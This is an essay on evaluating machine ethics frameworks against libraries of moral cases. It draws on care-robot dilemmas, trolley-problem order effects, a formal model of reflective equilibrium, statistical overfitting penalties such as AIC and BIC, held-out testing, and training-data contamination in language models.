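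An agreed standard cannot refute a moral theory. A utilitarian who fails a care home's test learns only that the home has chosen a different standard. That gives her no reason to think utilitarianism is wrong, just as failing a spelling test gives a spelling reformer no reason to think her proposals are bad.

It also matters who has to accept the standard, because one chosen only by customers leaves out some of the people with most at stake. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a self-driving car that must either kill five pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. Even if swerving is right, buyers may prefer a car that always protects the passenger, and the manufacturer has a commercial reason to please them, although the pedestrians never agreed to this. In a care home, relatives who pay the fees might want the robot to report everything, while the resident who hides his heart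 tablets would not.

### Rare situations

In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. LaCroix reports that the car's software apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and that it made no allowance for jaywalkers. An unfamiliar situation on the road can be fatal, whereas a chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose a game, as he and Luccioni point out.

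A high score is not a guarantee against mistakes. If a framework makes no mistakes on 200 cases drawn at random from the work it will do, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. (A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of cases.) At that rate, a robot that made 20 such decisions a day would make a mistake every three or four days on average. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 decisions probably won't appear among the 200 cases.

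A library of past cases can be useful for comparing frameworks even if it leaves out rare situations, provided nobody applies the results to situations unlike those in the library. Driving tests and medical examinations also sample a small part of what candidates will face, and they are still useful for comparing candidates. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore go too far when they conclude that rare situations would make ethics impossible to benchmark even if there were moral facts.

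### Keeping to the cases that ethicists agree on

Susan and Michael Anderson had already answered similar objections in 2019, in their part of the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues to critics of machine ethics. The Andersons rely on cases where applied ethicists agree about both the relevant features and the right decision. They would not let a machine act on its own in a domain where there is no consensus about what it should do.

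Researchers developing an elder-care robot think critics pay too much attention to life-and-death dilemmas. Most of the robot's choices are undramatic. It has to weigh duties such as reminding a patient about medication, respecting the patient's autonomy, looking for signs of incapacity and keeping its own battery charged.

This is a sensible policy, and it answers much of LaCroix and Luccioni's case. Consensus supplies a standard, the most contested dilemmas drop out, and a narrow domain contains fewer surprises. But undramatic cases can be contested too. Several contributors to the same paper discuss whether a care robot should bring a patient a fourth glass of wine:

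- The Andersons would consult the doctor's instructions. If she has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot should contact her and not bring the wine.
- Adam Poulsen, who studies care robots, would always put well-being ahead of pleasure.
- Erica Neely, a philosopher, thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. A robot responsible for the patient's health should probably refuse, but one that serves only as an extra pair of hands should bring the wine. In palliative care, the harm to the patient's health might not matter much.

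A fuller description of the case might reconcile these answers, but the contributors would then have to agree about each version of it.

It is also hard to keep a machine out of contested decisions. A robot can usually ask a person when it is unsure, but in the case of the hidden heart tablets, it can hardly ask the nurse for advice without giving the secret away, and doing nothing is itself a decision to keep the secret. A self-driving car may not have time to ask anyone.

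The policy creates another problem, because **cases with agreed verdicts often fail to distinguish between the frameworks.** This is partly because philosophers have spent centuries revising or abandoning theories that gave absurd answers to easy questions. The theories still in contention get most of those questions right and differ mainly on questions where thoughtful people also disagree.

In the earlier example, frameworks A and B gave different verdicts on 40 of the library's 200 cases. Suppose a panel of judges agrees about only six of those 40. If the organisers follow the Andersons and drop the other 34, A must match the panel's verdict on all six for its lead over B to be statistically significant. Five out of six is not enough, since a fair coin tossed six times gives a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. If the organisers keep the 34, they have more data, but some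 of the judges reject the verdicts on those cases.

### The surgeon and the five patients

In a few cases, people agree on the verdict but the frameworks differ. The best known is the surgeon case, in which killing one healthy visitor would provide organs for five patients. If nobody will ever find out, simple act utilitarianism requires the surgeon to kill the visitor. Almost everyone thinks that would be murder. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen makes the general point that act utilitarianism requires killing innocent people in unusual circumstances, rather than merely permitting it.

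Cases like this can eliminate a framework, but they are much less useful for ranking the others, because Kantians, virtue ethicists, contractualists and rule utilitarians can all condemn the surgeon. Even the elimination is open to challenge, since act utilitarians have several possible replies.

They can reject the intuition and insist that the surgeon should kill the visitor. Moral philosophers do this quite often. *Biting the bullet* (Herok, 2023) examines Michael Tooley's defence of infanticide, David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is a harm, and John Taurek's attack on the idea that numbers count in ethics. Herok argues that philosophers who dismiss intuitions so routinely cannot be using them as evidence. If this is right, a library that scores theories by their fit with intuitions applies a rule that moral philosophers do not follow.

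Herok considers eight ways to justify dismissing some intuitions while using others, and thinks they all fail. It still seems possible to do both, much as a chemist can discard an odd reading without giving up on measurement. Herok's three case studies also all concern philosophers known for startling conclusions. But his examples show that a determined utilitarian will respond to a low score by rejecting the standard.

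Utilitarians can also try to explain the intuition away. In a real hospital, the killing would probably do more harm than good. It would save a net four lives, but if there were a 5% chance of discovery, and discovery would frighten away enough patients to cause 100 deaths, the expected loss would be five lives and the act utilitarian would forbid the killing. A critic can stipulate that discovery is impossible. The utilitarian will reply that people never fully believe this, and that their revulsion comes from ordinary life, where a surgeon who killed patients would do enormous harm. On this view, the curators should remove the case because people are reacting to a different one. The reply is reasonable, but it may prove too much, because it also casts doubt on intuitions that utilitarians like to cite, such as the one in favour of diverting the trolley.

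Utilitarians can also move to rules. A rule that let surgeons kill visitors would make people avoid hospitals, so a rule utilitarian condemns the surgeon, as everybody else does. The case has then improved utilitarianism instead of eliminating it, and the organisers have a new framework to test. Critics object that someone who cares only about well-being has no good reason to keep a rule when breaking it would clearly save more lives.

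### How steady are people's verdicts?

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether judgements about such cases depend on things that should not matter. Kauppinen reviews three experiments on professional philosophers. In two of them, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked philosophers to rate, from 1 to 7, how bad it is to divert the trolley with a switch and how bad it is to push the man off the bridge. The table shows how many rated the two acts equally bad.

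| Experiment | Switch shown first | Bridge shown first |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 54% | 73% |
| 2015, with instructions to reflect carefully | 23% | 39% |

The order of the cases made a difference of 16 to 19 percentage points, even among people told to think carefully. Order did not change the majority view in either experiment, but the two experiments had different majority views. A curator using the 2012 figures would record the two acts as equally bad, while one using the 2015 figures would not.

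In the third experiment, Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer asked professional ethicists about a version of the bridge case with nine people on the track. The order of the cases reversed the majority verdict. Only 32% of those who saw this case first thought it acceptable to push the man, compared with 55% of those who had first seen a complicated case with six options.

Another philosopher, Edouard Machery, concludes from findings like these that people should suspend judgement about unusual philosophical cases, though not about ordinary situations. He thinks unusual cases mislead people partly because they separate features that normally go together. For example, violence usually does more harm than good, but pushing the man saves more lives than it ends. Following Machery's advice would make the trial even harder, because it would remove the cases most likely to distinguish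 between the frameworks.

Kauppinen thinks the experiments show less than they seem to. Philosophers normally use a thought experiment to test a particular principle and compare it with related cases, and an online questionnaire removes that context. He thinks order matters because the case shown first makes some reasons more noticeable than others. The trolley cases involve genuine reasons that conflict, such as the reason to help more people and the reason not to use anyone as a means. Order therefore shifts weak intuitions, such as the one about the switch, but not strong ones, such as the one against pushing. Kauppinen adds that philosophers in practice give weak intuitions less weight and check them against independently plausible principles, and that their colleagues are quick to point out mistakes.

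The salience explanation fits the first two experiments well but the third less well, because there the verdict on pushing, supposedly the strong one, moved by 23 points. Kauppinen attributes the ethicists' answers to the six-option case to a decoy option, dropping two people onto the track, which makes pushing one look good by comparison. But the decoy does not fully explain why so many still approved of pushing in the simpler case that followed.

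Kauppinen's defence is also of limited help to the curators of a case library. A crowdworker labelling a two-sentence example has no theory to test, no related cases to compare and no colleague to object. This is much closer to answering a questionnaire than to the philosophical practice Kauppinen defends. He also accepts the philosopher Regina Rini's point that philosophers may be best placed to judge a case precisely when a prior commitment is most likely to bias them. Curators could at least show the cases in random order and ask judges how confident they are, since the studies Kauppinen cites found that confident judgements shift less.

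### Letting principles correct verdicts

If some verdicts are firmer than others, it makes little sense to treat them all as fixed data. The main alternative is reflective equilibrium. As Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, recount, Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference, and Rawls named it and brought it into ethics. You start from the judgements you are inclined to accept and look for principles that would systematise them. Where the two conflict, you revise one or the other, and you continue until they fit. (Dworkin's judge, who weighs fit with precedent against justice, does something similar.)

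The judgements can be about general principles as well as cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality". Someone's conviction that everyone's life counts equally can therefore weigh against their verdict on the surgeon. A framework would get no credit for matching that conviction in a trial that scores only verdicts on cases.

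Descriptions of the method tend to be vague about when to give up a verdict and when to give up a principle. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, replaced the vague parts with formulas. Their model has a fixed list of n sentences about some topic, which people can accept or deny, and the logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences and denials that the person accepts. A theory is a set of principles drawn from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from them. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, assess the combination:

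- **Account (A)** measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each consequence that the person has taken no view on costs 0.3. Then A = 1 − (points ÷ n)².
- **Systematicity (S)** measures how much the theory gets out of how few principles: S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ size of the content)².
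- **Faithfulness (F)** measures how far the person has kept to their starting commitments. Each one dropped or reversed costs 1 point, and F = 1 − (points ÷ n)².

The overall value is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = (weight of A × A) + (weight of S × S) + (weight of F × F)

The person first picks the theory that gives the highest Z while keeping the commitments fixed, then picks the commitments that give the highest Z while keeping the theory fixed, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends and that Z never falls, but it can stop short of the best combination of theory and commitments. In 500 simulations with random starting conditions, 95% ended at the highest available Z, and in another 500 with random weights, 88% did.

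### How the weights decide the winner

The surgeon case shows what the weights do. Suppose the list contains ten sentences: six verdicts on everyday cases, "the surgeon may not kill the visitor", and three principles. A person who initially accepts all seven verdicts compares two frameworks. The sentences are invented, but the formulas come from the model.

The utilitarian framework has one principle, "do whatever saves the most lives". It implies the six everyday verdicts and also that the surgeon may kill. The mixed framework has two principles. "Help people in danger" implies the six everyday verdicts, and "never kill one patient to save others" implies the verdict that the surgeon may not kill.

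Suppose the person brings their commitments fully into line with whichever framework they adopt. They then have to give up one starting commitment to adopt the utilitarian framework, so F = 1 − (1 ÷ 10)² = 0.99. They can keep all seven under the mixed framework, but it needs a second principle. It settles all ten sentences, since it also rules out the utilitarian principle, so S = 1 − (1 ÷ 10)² = 0.99.

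| Framework | A | S | F | Z with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Z with weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The utilitarian framework wins if systematicity has more weight than faithfulness, and the mixed framework wins if it has less. The verdicts, principles and logic are the same in both columns. In their own examples, Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, which would favour the utilitarian framework here. With those weights, rejecting the intuition about the surgeon counts as an improvement in the model.

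Beisbart and colleagues do not claim that these weights are the right ones. They suggest that the weights might be part of the method, depend on the topic, or be up to each person, and they admit that the last option could make the method seem arbitrary. Even fixed weights do not always produce a single answer. In one of the researchers' examples, two incompatible theories systematise the five initial commitments equally well, so the program has to choose between them at random.

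The wording of the principles matters too. The model penalizes a framework for having more principles, so supporters of the mixed framework could avoid the penalty by merging theirs into one sentence, "help people in danger, but never by killing a patient". Beisbart and colleagues suggest keeping complicated principles off the list. But whoever draws up the list would then decide which principles are too complicated, and that decision could determine which framework wins.

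The basic model also gives every commitment the same weight, so a conviction about murder counts for no more than one about a white lie. Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add weights for commitments. If the penalty for reversing the verdict on the surgeon were 3 points instead of 1, the utilitarian framework's faithfulness would fall to 0.91. Its total under the first set of weights would then be 0.991, below the mixed framework's 0.996. The judges' confidence ratings would be a natural source for the commitment weights.

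Different people may also end up in different equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community and found it surprisingly difficult for its members to converge on a small number of equilibria, although each reached one. A care home may not need that much agreement. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a research project based on the formal model, includes Richard Lohse's simulations of what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. In such a consensus, people with different moral outlooks each have their own moral reasons to accept the same political arrangements.

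A theorem in the original paper would help organisers who cannot agree on the weights. For a fixed list of sentences and fixed starting commitments, if several sets of weights lead to exactly the same best combinations of theory and commitments, so does every compromise between those sets. A care home could therefore ask its nurses, its residents and their families for the weights each group would defend. If all three sets produced the same result, the groups would not need to settle on one. Otherwise, they would have to discuss how much simplicity is worth and how firmly to hold to a verdict like the one about the surgeon.

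## Overfitting a framework to its cases

Beisbart and colleagues' formal model of reflective equilibrium deducts points from a framework for every extra principle. Statisticians use similar penalties to prevent overfitting, in which a flexible model matches old data so closely that it reproduces their errors and predicts new data badly. A moral framework with enough exceptions can overfit a case library in the same way.

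### Fitting a curve to a mistake

Suppose sorting a care home's laundry takes exactly one minute per resident. Someone times the job for one, two, three and four residents and writes down 1, 2, 3 and 5 minutes. The last figure is wrong because they stopped the clock late. The best straight line through these points misses all four slightly. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, passes through all of them.

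| Residents | True time | Straight line | Cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (timed) | 4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 5 (not timed) | 5 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 6 (not timed) | 6 | 7.3 | 16 |

The cubic curve fits the old data better but is useless for planning. With six residents, one late click of the stopwatch shifts the straight line's prediction by 1.3 minutes and the curve's by ten. A model's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a model with many parameters has many degrees of freedom.

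### When a close match is a warning

Suppose ten of a library's 100 verdicts are wrong. A perfect framework would match only the other 90, so a framework that matches 97 must reproduce at least seven of the ten mistakes. If every case has two possible verdicts, this framework gets between 87 and 93 cases right. It gets 93 right if it reproduces seven mistakes and matches all 90 correct verdicts, and 87 right if it reproduces all ten mistakes and misses three correct verdicts.

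A lower score is not necessarily better. A framework that matches 88 verdicts could be right about anywhere from 78 to 98 of the cases, depending on how many of its 12 mismatches are cases the library got wrong. Curators can recognize the score of 97 as a warning only if they have some idea of the library's error rate. They can roughly estimate that rate by having other people judge a sample again, as Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin did with ETHICS, although a disagreement does not show which side is wrong.

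### How much error to expect

The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to ethics in *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), which treats people's intuitions about particular cases as data points and moral principles as the curve. A complete hypothesis combines a set of principles with an account of how intuitions differ from the truth. To compare hypotheses, you multiply how plausible each one was beforehand (its prior) by how probable it makes the intuitions that people actually have (its likelihood).

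The more errors you expect in the recorded verdicts, the stronger the case for simple principles. Suppose a simple framework and a complicated one agree on all but three cases in a library, and the complicated one matches the recorded verdict on all three. Before looking at any cases, you thought the simple one was 100 times as plausible. If each verdict has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, each of the three cases favours the complicated framework by a factor of (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*.

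| Chance that a verdict is wrong | What the three cases show | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,859 to 1 for the complicated framework | Complicated, by 69 to 1 |
| 20% | 64 to 1 for the complicated framework | Simple, by 1.6 to 1 |
| 30% | 12.7 to 1 for the complicated framework | Simple, by 7.9 to 1 |

The prior of 100 to 1 is made up, and it matters a great deal. Hanson uses this to explain why people with similar intuitions can reach very different reflective equilibria.

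He also thinks that some intuitions deserve less trust than others. He suspects error when an intuition arose by historical accident or hides a bias towards oneself or one's group, and he finds both signs in intuitions about health care. He thinks that our ancestors cared for the sick largely to show loyalty to their allies, and that people are mostly unaware of this motive. He would therefore fit principles mainly to cases outside medicine and then apply them to medicine. For the resident who hides his heart tablets, this would mean discounting the feeling that a nurse has to know, and asking how people judge other secrets that endanger only the person who confides them.

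Hanson admits that no account of how these behaviours evolved is widely accepted, so his conclusions about health care are speculative. The statistical point does not depend on them. He adds that distrusting many intuitions might lead someone to a very simple theory such as utilitarianism, but it doesn't have to.

### Theories that one bad verdict can sink

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) accuses his own profession of overfitting. Philosophers often abandon a general theory when somebody describes a case where it seems to give the wrong answer. Williamson calls this method error-fragile, a term he takes from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, because a single mistaken verdict can eliminate a true theory for good.

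A library of cases will almost certainly contain some mistaken verdicts. If each verdict in a library of 100 is 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.6%. According to Williamson, more careful judgement would not help much, because many errors come from heuristics, the quick rules of thumb that nearly everyone uses. People who repeat a thought experiment apply the same heuristic and make the same mistake.

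His remedy is to use theories with few degrees of freedom. Such a theory can't be adjusted to fit every mistaken verdict, so some mistakes will conflict with it, and somebody may notice the conflict and check the verdict. His main example is the long attempt to define knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck, and who therefore did not seem to have knowledge. Philosophers responded by adding clauses to the definition. Others found counterexamples to the new clauses, and the definitions kept changing and growing more complicated.

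Williamson thinks some complications are justified. In logic, he regards Saul Kripke's introduction of "possible worlds" around 1960 as a great success, although it added a parameter. He also thinks that anyone who blames an inconvenient verdict on a heuristic should say which heuristic it is, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces the verdict. A utilitarian who blames our horror at the murderous surgeon on our experience of ordinary hospitals has begun to identify a heuristic, but still needs evidence that people use it.

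A trial that counts matches is less fragile than the method Williamson attacks, because one wrong verdict takes one point from a framework instead of eliminating it. This fits Weinberg's (2016) more general argument, in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, that nobody can say whether intuitions are trustworthy enough without knowing what inferences people will draw from them. But counting matches also encourages overfitting, because it rewards supporters for patching their framework after every lost point.

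### Kant on marriage

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers extends the worry about overfitting to normative ethics. She distinguishes moral laws, which help to make acts right or wrong, from moral models, which take a description of a case and predict the moral facts about it. A framework in a trial is a moral model. Like many scientific models, it can be useful without being exactly true.

Powers's main example is Kant. His rule against treating anyone merely as a means applies equally to men and women. Yet he asserted that husbands were superior to wives, and saw no conflict between this and the equality of the partners. Powers does not claim to know how Kant reached this position. She describes the result as a model with a parameter added to fit the opinions of the people he knew, who saw nothing unusual in unequal marriages.

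She identifies four harms in overfitting, and the marriage clause illustrates all of them. Overfitting encourages unprincipled repairs, because nothing in Kant's principle calls for the clause. It produces an uninformative match that suggests a connection that does not exist, since a modeller who may add clauses freely can match any set of opinions. It leads to bad predictions, because a model that includes the superiority of husbands will also justify unequal pay and the exclusion of women from public life. And it hides bad data. If Kant had refused to add the clause, the clash between his principle and the common view of marriage might have made him doubt that view.

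Powers thinks present-day ethicists run the same risks. When a principle implies something unwelcome about a new variant of the trolley problem, they normally revise the principle. The index of a 2022 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under that problem, many with variations of their own. Ethics has no accepted practice for deciding when to stop revising.

### The price of an exception

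Statisticians do have such practices. One is to charge a model for its parameters. The best-known formula is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *L* is the likelihood, and ln is the natural logarithm. The model with the lower score is better.

To apply this to a moral framework, suppose it has the same chance of missing the recorded verdict in every case, and estimate that chance from its results. If it matches 88 verdicts out of 100, then *L* = 0.88⁸⁸ × 0.12¹², and −2 ln *L* comes to 73.4. If it matches 97, −2 ln *L* is 26.9. (Counting the estimated error rate as one more parameter would add 2 to every AIC score and leave the gaps unchanged.)

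The table compares a simple framework with one full of exceptions. It shows two possible parameter counts for the exceptions because nobody can be sure of the true number. It also gives the scores under two other common formulas. One corrects AIC for small samples by adding 2*k*(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* − *k* − 1), where *n* is the number of cases. The other, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with ln *n*, which is about 4.6 for 100 cases.

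| Framework | Matches | Parameters | AIC | AIC, corrected | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 88 | 2 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 82.6 |
| Full of exceptions | 97 | 20 | 66.9 | 77.6 | 119.1 |
| Full of exceptions | 97 | 30 | 86.9 | 113.9 | 165.1 |

With 20 parameters, the complicated framework wins under plain AIC, ties under the corrected version and loses badly under BIC. With 30, it loses under all three. Under plain AIC, the break-even point is between 25 and 26 parameters. The corrected version is better than plain AIC here because 20 parameters are a lot for 100 cases. But the result still depends on the number of parameters, which supporters of each framework would count differently.

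Suppose the simple framework is given a list of nine named cases in which it should reverse its verdict, so that it now matches 97 of the 100 cases. If each exception counts as one parameter, *k* is 11 and the AIC is 48.9, the best score so far, although the list is pure memorisation and doesn't help with any new case. The parameter count ignores the choice of exceptions, and there are about 1.9 trillion ways to pick nine cases from 100. A formula that penalised this choice instead of the nine extra parameters would add about 57 for it and bring the score to 87.5, worse than the simple framework's original 77.4.

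### What counts as a parameter?

Williamson acknowledges that counting parameters is only a rough guide to complexity. A wave-shaped curve has three parameters (height, frequency and starting point), one fewer than a cubic, yet it can pass through almost any set of points if its frequency is high enough. A mathematician can also encode several numbers as one. He thinks philosophers can rarely count degrees of freedom literally and must rely on experience to tell when there are too many.

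The parameters of a moral theory are especially hard to count. A machine can't apply "maximise well-being" without a figure for every kind of harm and benefit, even though the theory is worded as a single principle. "Do what a virtuous person would do" leaves all its parameters implicit in the virtuous person's judgement. A consequentializer can put any number of exceptions into one ranking of outcomes and call it a single principle.

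Kit Fine, a philosopher and logician whose theory of meaning is one of Williamson's targets, disputes what should count as a degree of freedom. Fine's theory specifies separately what would make a sentence true and what would make it false, and Williamson objects that this adds a degree of freedom. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson’s ‘Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy’*, Fine replies that Williamson's own approach also depends on a choice, namely which possible worlds there are. Williamson would say that the set of possible worlds is a constant, like the speed of light, because nobody adjusts it to fit the data. Fine says the same about the relation in his theory that determines what makes a basic sentence false.

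The same argument could arise over almost any moral theory. A utilitarian will say that the equal weight given to each person's well-being is a constant, while a critic who believes in special duties to family will call that weight a parameter the utilitarian has set to 1. A practical rule for a trial would be to treat whatever a theory's supporters publish before seeing the cases as a constant, and whatever they change afterwards as a parameter.

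That rule would be fair to new frameworks but too lenient on old ones, which philosophers have already revised to handle famous cases. Rule utilitarianism, for example, already has an answer to the surgeon case built in before testing starts, and the count would not include that revision.

Powers would give simplicity a smaller role than any of these formulas do. She accepts it as a tiebreaker between models that are otherwise equally good. A complicated model may explain more or cover more cases, and she doubts that anyone knows how to weigh those advantages against simplicity. Hanson's calculation gives simplicity more weight than Powers does whenever the verdicts are unreliable. His argument is better where curators can estimate the error rate, but for most moral libraries they can estimate it only roughly.

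### Keeping some cases back

Scientists usually check for overfitting by setting some data aside, building the model on the rest and testing it on the held-out data. They don't need to count parameters to do this. The cubic curve would have failed this test once someone timed the laundry for six residents.

Powers doubts that holding back cases will work in ethics. She asks how anyone would choose which ones, and whether ethicists have enough good cases to spare.

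Her second doubt is well founded. Suppose that the simple framework alone matches the verdict on 12% of new cases, and the complicated one alone on 4%. If the organisers hold back 30 cases, they can expect about five where only one framework matches, and the simple one would win about four of those. A fair coin tossed five times gives a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. For an 8-point lead to reach the usual threshold for significance, the organisers would need about 100 held-out cases, as many as the whole library contained.

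Cross-validation makes better use of a small library. The organisers divide the 100 cases into ten groups, fit the framework to nine groups, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested it on every group. They can then use every case for both fitting and testing. The method suits a program that estimates weights from cases, since it can start afresh each time, but a philosopher cannot forget a case such as the man on the bridge and rebuild a theory without it.

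Choosing which cases to hold back is easier than Powers suggests, but random selection would be a mistake if the library contained 25 versions of the trolley problem. It would hold back some versions and not others, so a framework could pass because its supporters had already adjusted it to similar cases. The organisers should instead hold back whole families of cases. A framework adjusted to trolley problems would then have to handle cases about secrets or promises.

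Her other objection is harder to answer. Forecasters can check their predictions by looking at the sky, but there is no similar way to check whether it is right to turn the trolley. A held-out test only compares a framework with more verdicts from the same people. If they all share a prejudice, a framework that reproduces it will do well on the held-out cases too. Kant's marriage clause would have passed easily, because his contemporaries would have approved of unequal pay as readily as they approved of obedient wives.

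Scientists also check whether several models agree, and suspect any model that differs from the rest. Powers rejects this check for ethics, because the frameworks' disagreement about harming one person to save many is what ethicists want to resolve. A majority of frameworks has no special authority on that question, particularly when their authors learned from the same textbooks.

### Trolleys and tractors

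Because Powers finds the models so difficult to check, she proposes limits on the cases used to revise them. She thinks ethicists should be most willing to revise a model in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that all call for the same kind of moral evaluation. The rule "you can harm one person to save many" generates both the case of the bystander who can divert the trolley and the case of the man on the bridge, so a model designed for such choices should be tested against both.

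Powers is less sure about two of Kamm's cases. In the Tractor Case, a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people. Turning the trolley sends it into one person, and hitting that person stops the tractor. In Tractor Case II, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor, so hitting the one person does nothing to help. Powers thinks the simple rule may need an extra clause about tractors to give the right verdicts in these cases. If a good model gives an answer that seems bad here, perhaps it was a mistake to apply the model to these cases, since a model doesn't have to cover every case as a moral law would.

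This advice is sensible for a care robot. No resident will ever face a trolley and a tractor at once, and if designers altered the framework to handle both, it might do worse on cases about secrets and tablets.

For comparing frameworks, however, the tractor cases are better evidence than they look. The bridge case differs from the original trolley problem in several ways, including physical contact with the victim, while the two tractor cases differ in only one important respect, whether harming the one person helps to save the five. An act utilitarian thinks this is morally irrelevant, but a supporter of double effect thinks it may be decisive. Both cases could also be generated by a fairly short rule, such as "add a second threat, and vary what stops it". But whether a rule is simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so curators have some freedom to exclude cases they dislike.

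Powers offers no exact test of simplicity and accepts that some cases like Kamm's may matter for other reasons. But her teaching suggests a practical test. When she gives small groups of undergraduates five minutes to invent their own Gettier cases, they almost always succeed, which she takes as a sign that the cases share a clear structure. Curators could ask newcomers to invent moral cases of a given type and distrust any type that the newcomers cannot reproduce.

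Cases generated by a simple rule can still leave out too much. The Moral Machine's computer-generated scenarios would pass Powers's test more easily than any philosopher's collection, but they include no promises or personal relationships.

### Noise, bias and real complexity

All these remedies come from fields where many errors are random. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that errors in philosophical intuition mostly come from systematic bias, which preferring simple theories does not reduce. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examined four explanations of why simplicity counts in favour of scientific theories. He found that none extended naturally to the two philosophical debates he considered, neither of which was about ethics.

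Kant's marriage clause supports McIntyre. Imagine a library of 100 cases from Kant's time, ten of which approve of requiring wives to obey. Suppose Kant's principle on its own has two parameters and matches 89 verdicts, for an AIC of 73.3. With the marriage clause, it has three parameters and matches 99 verdicts, for an AIC of 17.2. The penalty for the extra parameter is tiny compared with the improvement in fit, because one short clause captures the prejudice shared by all ten cases. A statistician would hardly call this overfitting, since the clause would continue to predict people's opinions accurately.

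Williamson and Powers can still reply that a rigid theory makes bias easier to notice. Without the clause, 10 of the 11 mismatches are about wives, and a pattern that striking could lead someone to ask why. But they cannot use the formula to decide whether to correct the principle or the verdicts. For that, they need a moral argument or independent evidence about where the verdicts came from, such as Hanson's two signs of error.

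Particularists have a different objection, that the complexity may be real. Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, contrasts them with "bullet biters", who choose a simple principle and follow it even when its conclusions seem strange. He reads Williamson's book as a defence of biting bullets, on the grounds that a theory can explain our judgements only if it can also conflict with them. A particularist will answer that morality might have no simple pattern, in which case a simple theory gets the hard cases wrong. Scientists face the same problem. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), a reassessment of simplicity in scientific modelling, concludes that more complex models are sometimes essential for progress.

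The formulas can still favor a complicated framework if its extra parameters improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for them, which happens more easily when there are more cases. If the two frameworks kept their match rates of 88% and 97% in a library of 1,000 cases, the complicated one would have the better (lower) score under plain AIC, 329 against 738, even with 30 parameters. Someone who thinks morality needs 30 parameters therefore has a good reason to collect more cases. More cases don't help a particularist who adds a new exception for every few of them, because the number of parameters grows in proportion to the library.

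A case-based machine can reduce overfitting without adopting any principles. Suppose 10% of its stored verdicts are wrong, at random. If it copies the verdict of the single nearest case, it will be wrong at least about 10% of the time, however good the comparison. If it takes a majority vote among the five nearest cases, and all five really are alike, the chance that at least three are wrong is 0.9%. Voting reduces the effect of random errors but does not correct a prejudice that the verdicts share.

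Other critics think Williamson is too ready to call a verdict a mistake. In *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*, Leiter (2025) asked readers of his philosophy blog about Greco's published review of the book. One replied that ordinary slips of the tongue are easy to identify as departures from competent speech, but that Williamson applies the label "mistake" to robust patterns in how people use words, which a theory of language ought to explain. The objection is strong for language, where usage largely determines meaning, but weaker for ethics, unless one thinks that widespread agreement makes a moral verdict correct.

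Another reader suggested that, besides accepting a flawed theory or complicating it, one could suspend judgement until a better theory comes along. This is reasonable for someone who doubts one of Euclid's axioms and has never heard of any other geometry. The organisers of a trial could also suspend judgement by declining to name a winner, but the robot can't wait for a better theory because it has to decide tonight whether to speak to the nurse.

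### Dilemmas that language models have already read

When a language model applies the frameworks, its training data may already contain the test cases, a problem researchers call contamination. The trolley problem and its standard answers appear in textbooks, encyclopedias and many web pages. A model asked for the utilitarian verdict on the man on the bridge could repeat what utilitarians usually say without applying the theory to the facts. Its score would then overstate how faithfully it applies the theory to cases that nobody has written about.

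Researchers can measure memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. Estimates by Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and their colleagues, published between 2022 and 2025, suggest that language models have memorised roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of their training data, and sometimes up to 16% after further training. These are approximate lower limits, because companies build in safeguards against reciting the text. They are also a poor guide to whether a model has learned the standard answer to a famous dilemma, because it can learn that answer from thousands of different discussions without storing any of them exactly.

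Counting a model's parameters does not show whether it has overfit. Modern models have billions of parameters, and many still predict new data well. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks could memorise a set of pictures with randomly shuffled labels. The same networks also memorised the whole set when trained on the correct labels, but they still did well on new pictures. A model that has the capacity to overfit has therefore not necessarily done so, and only new cases can show whether it has.

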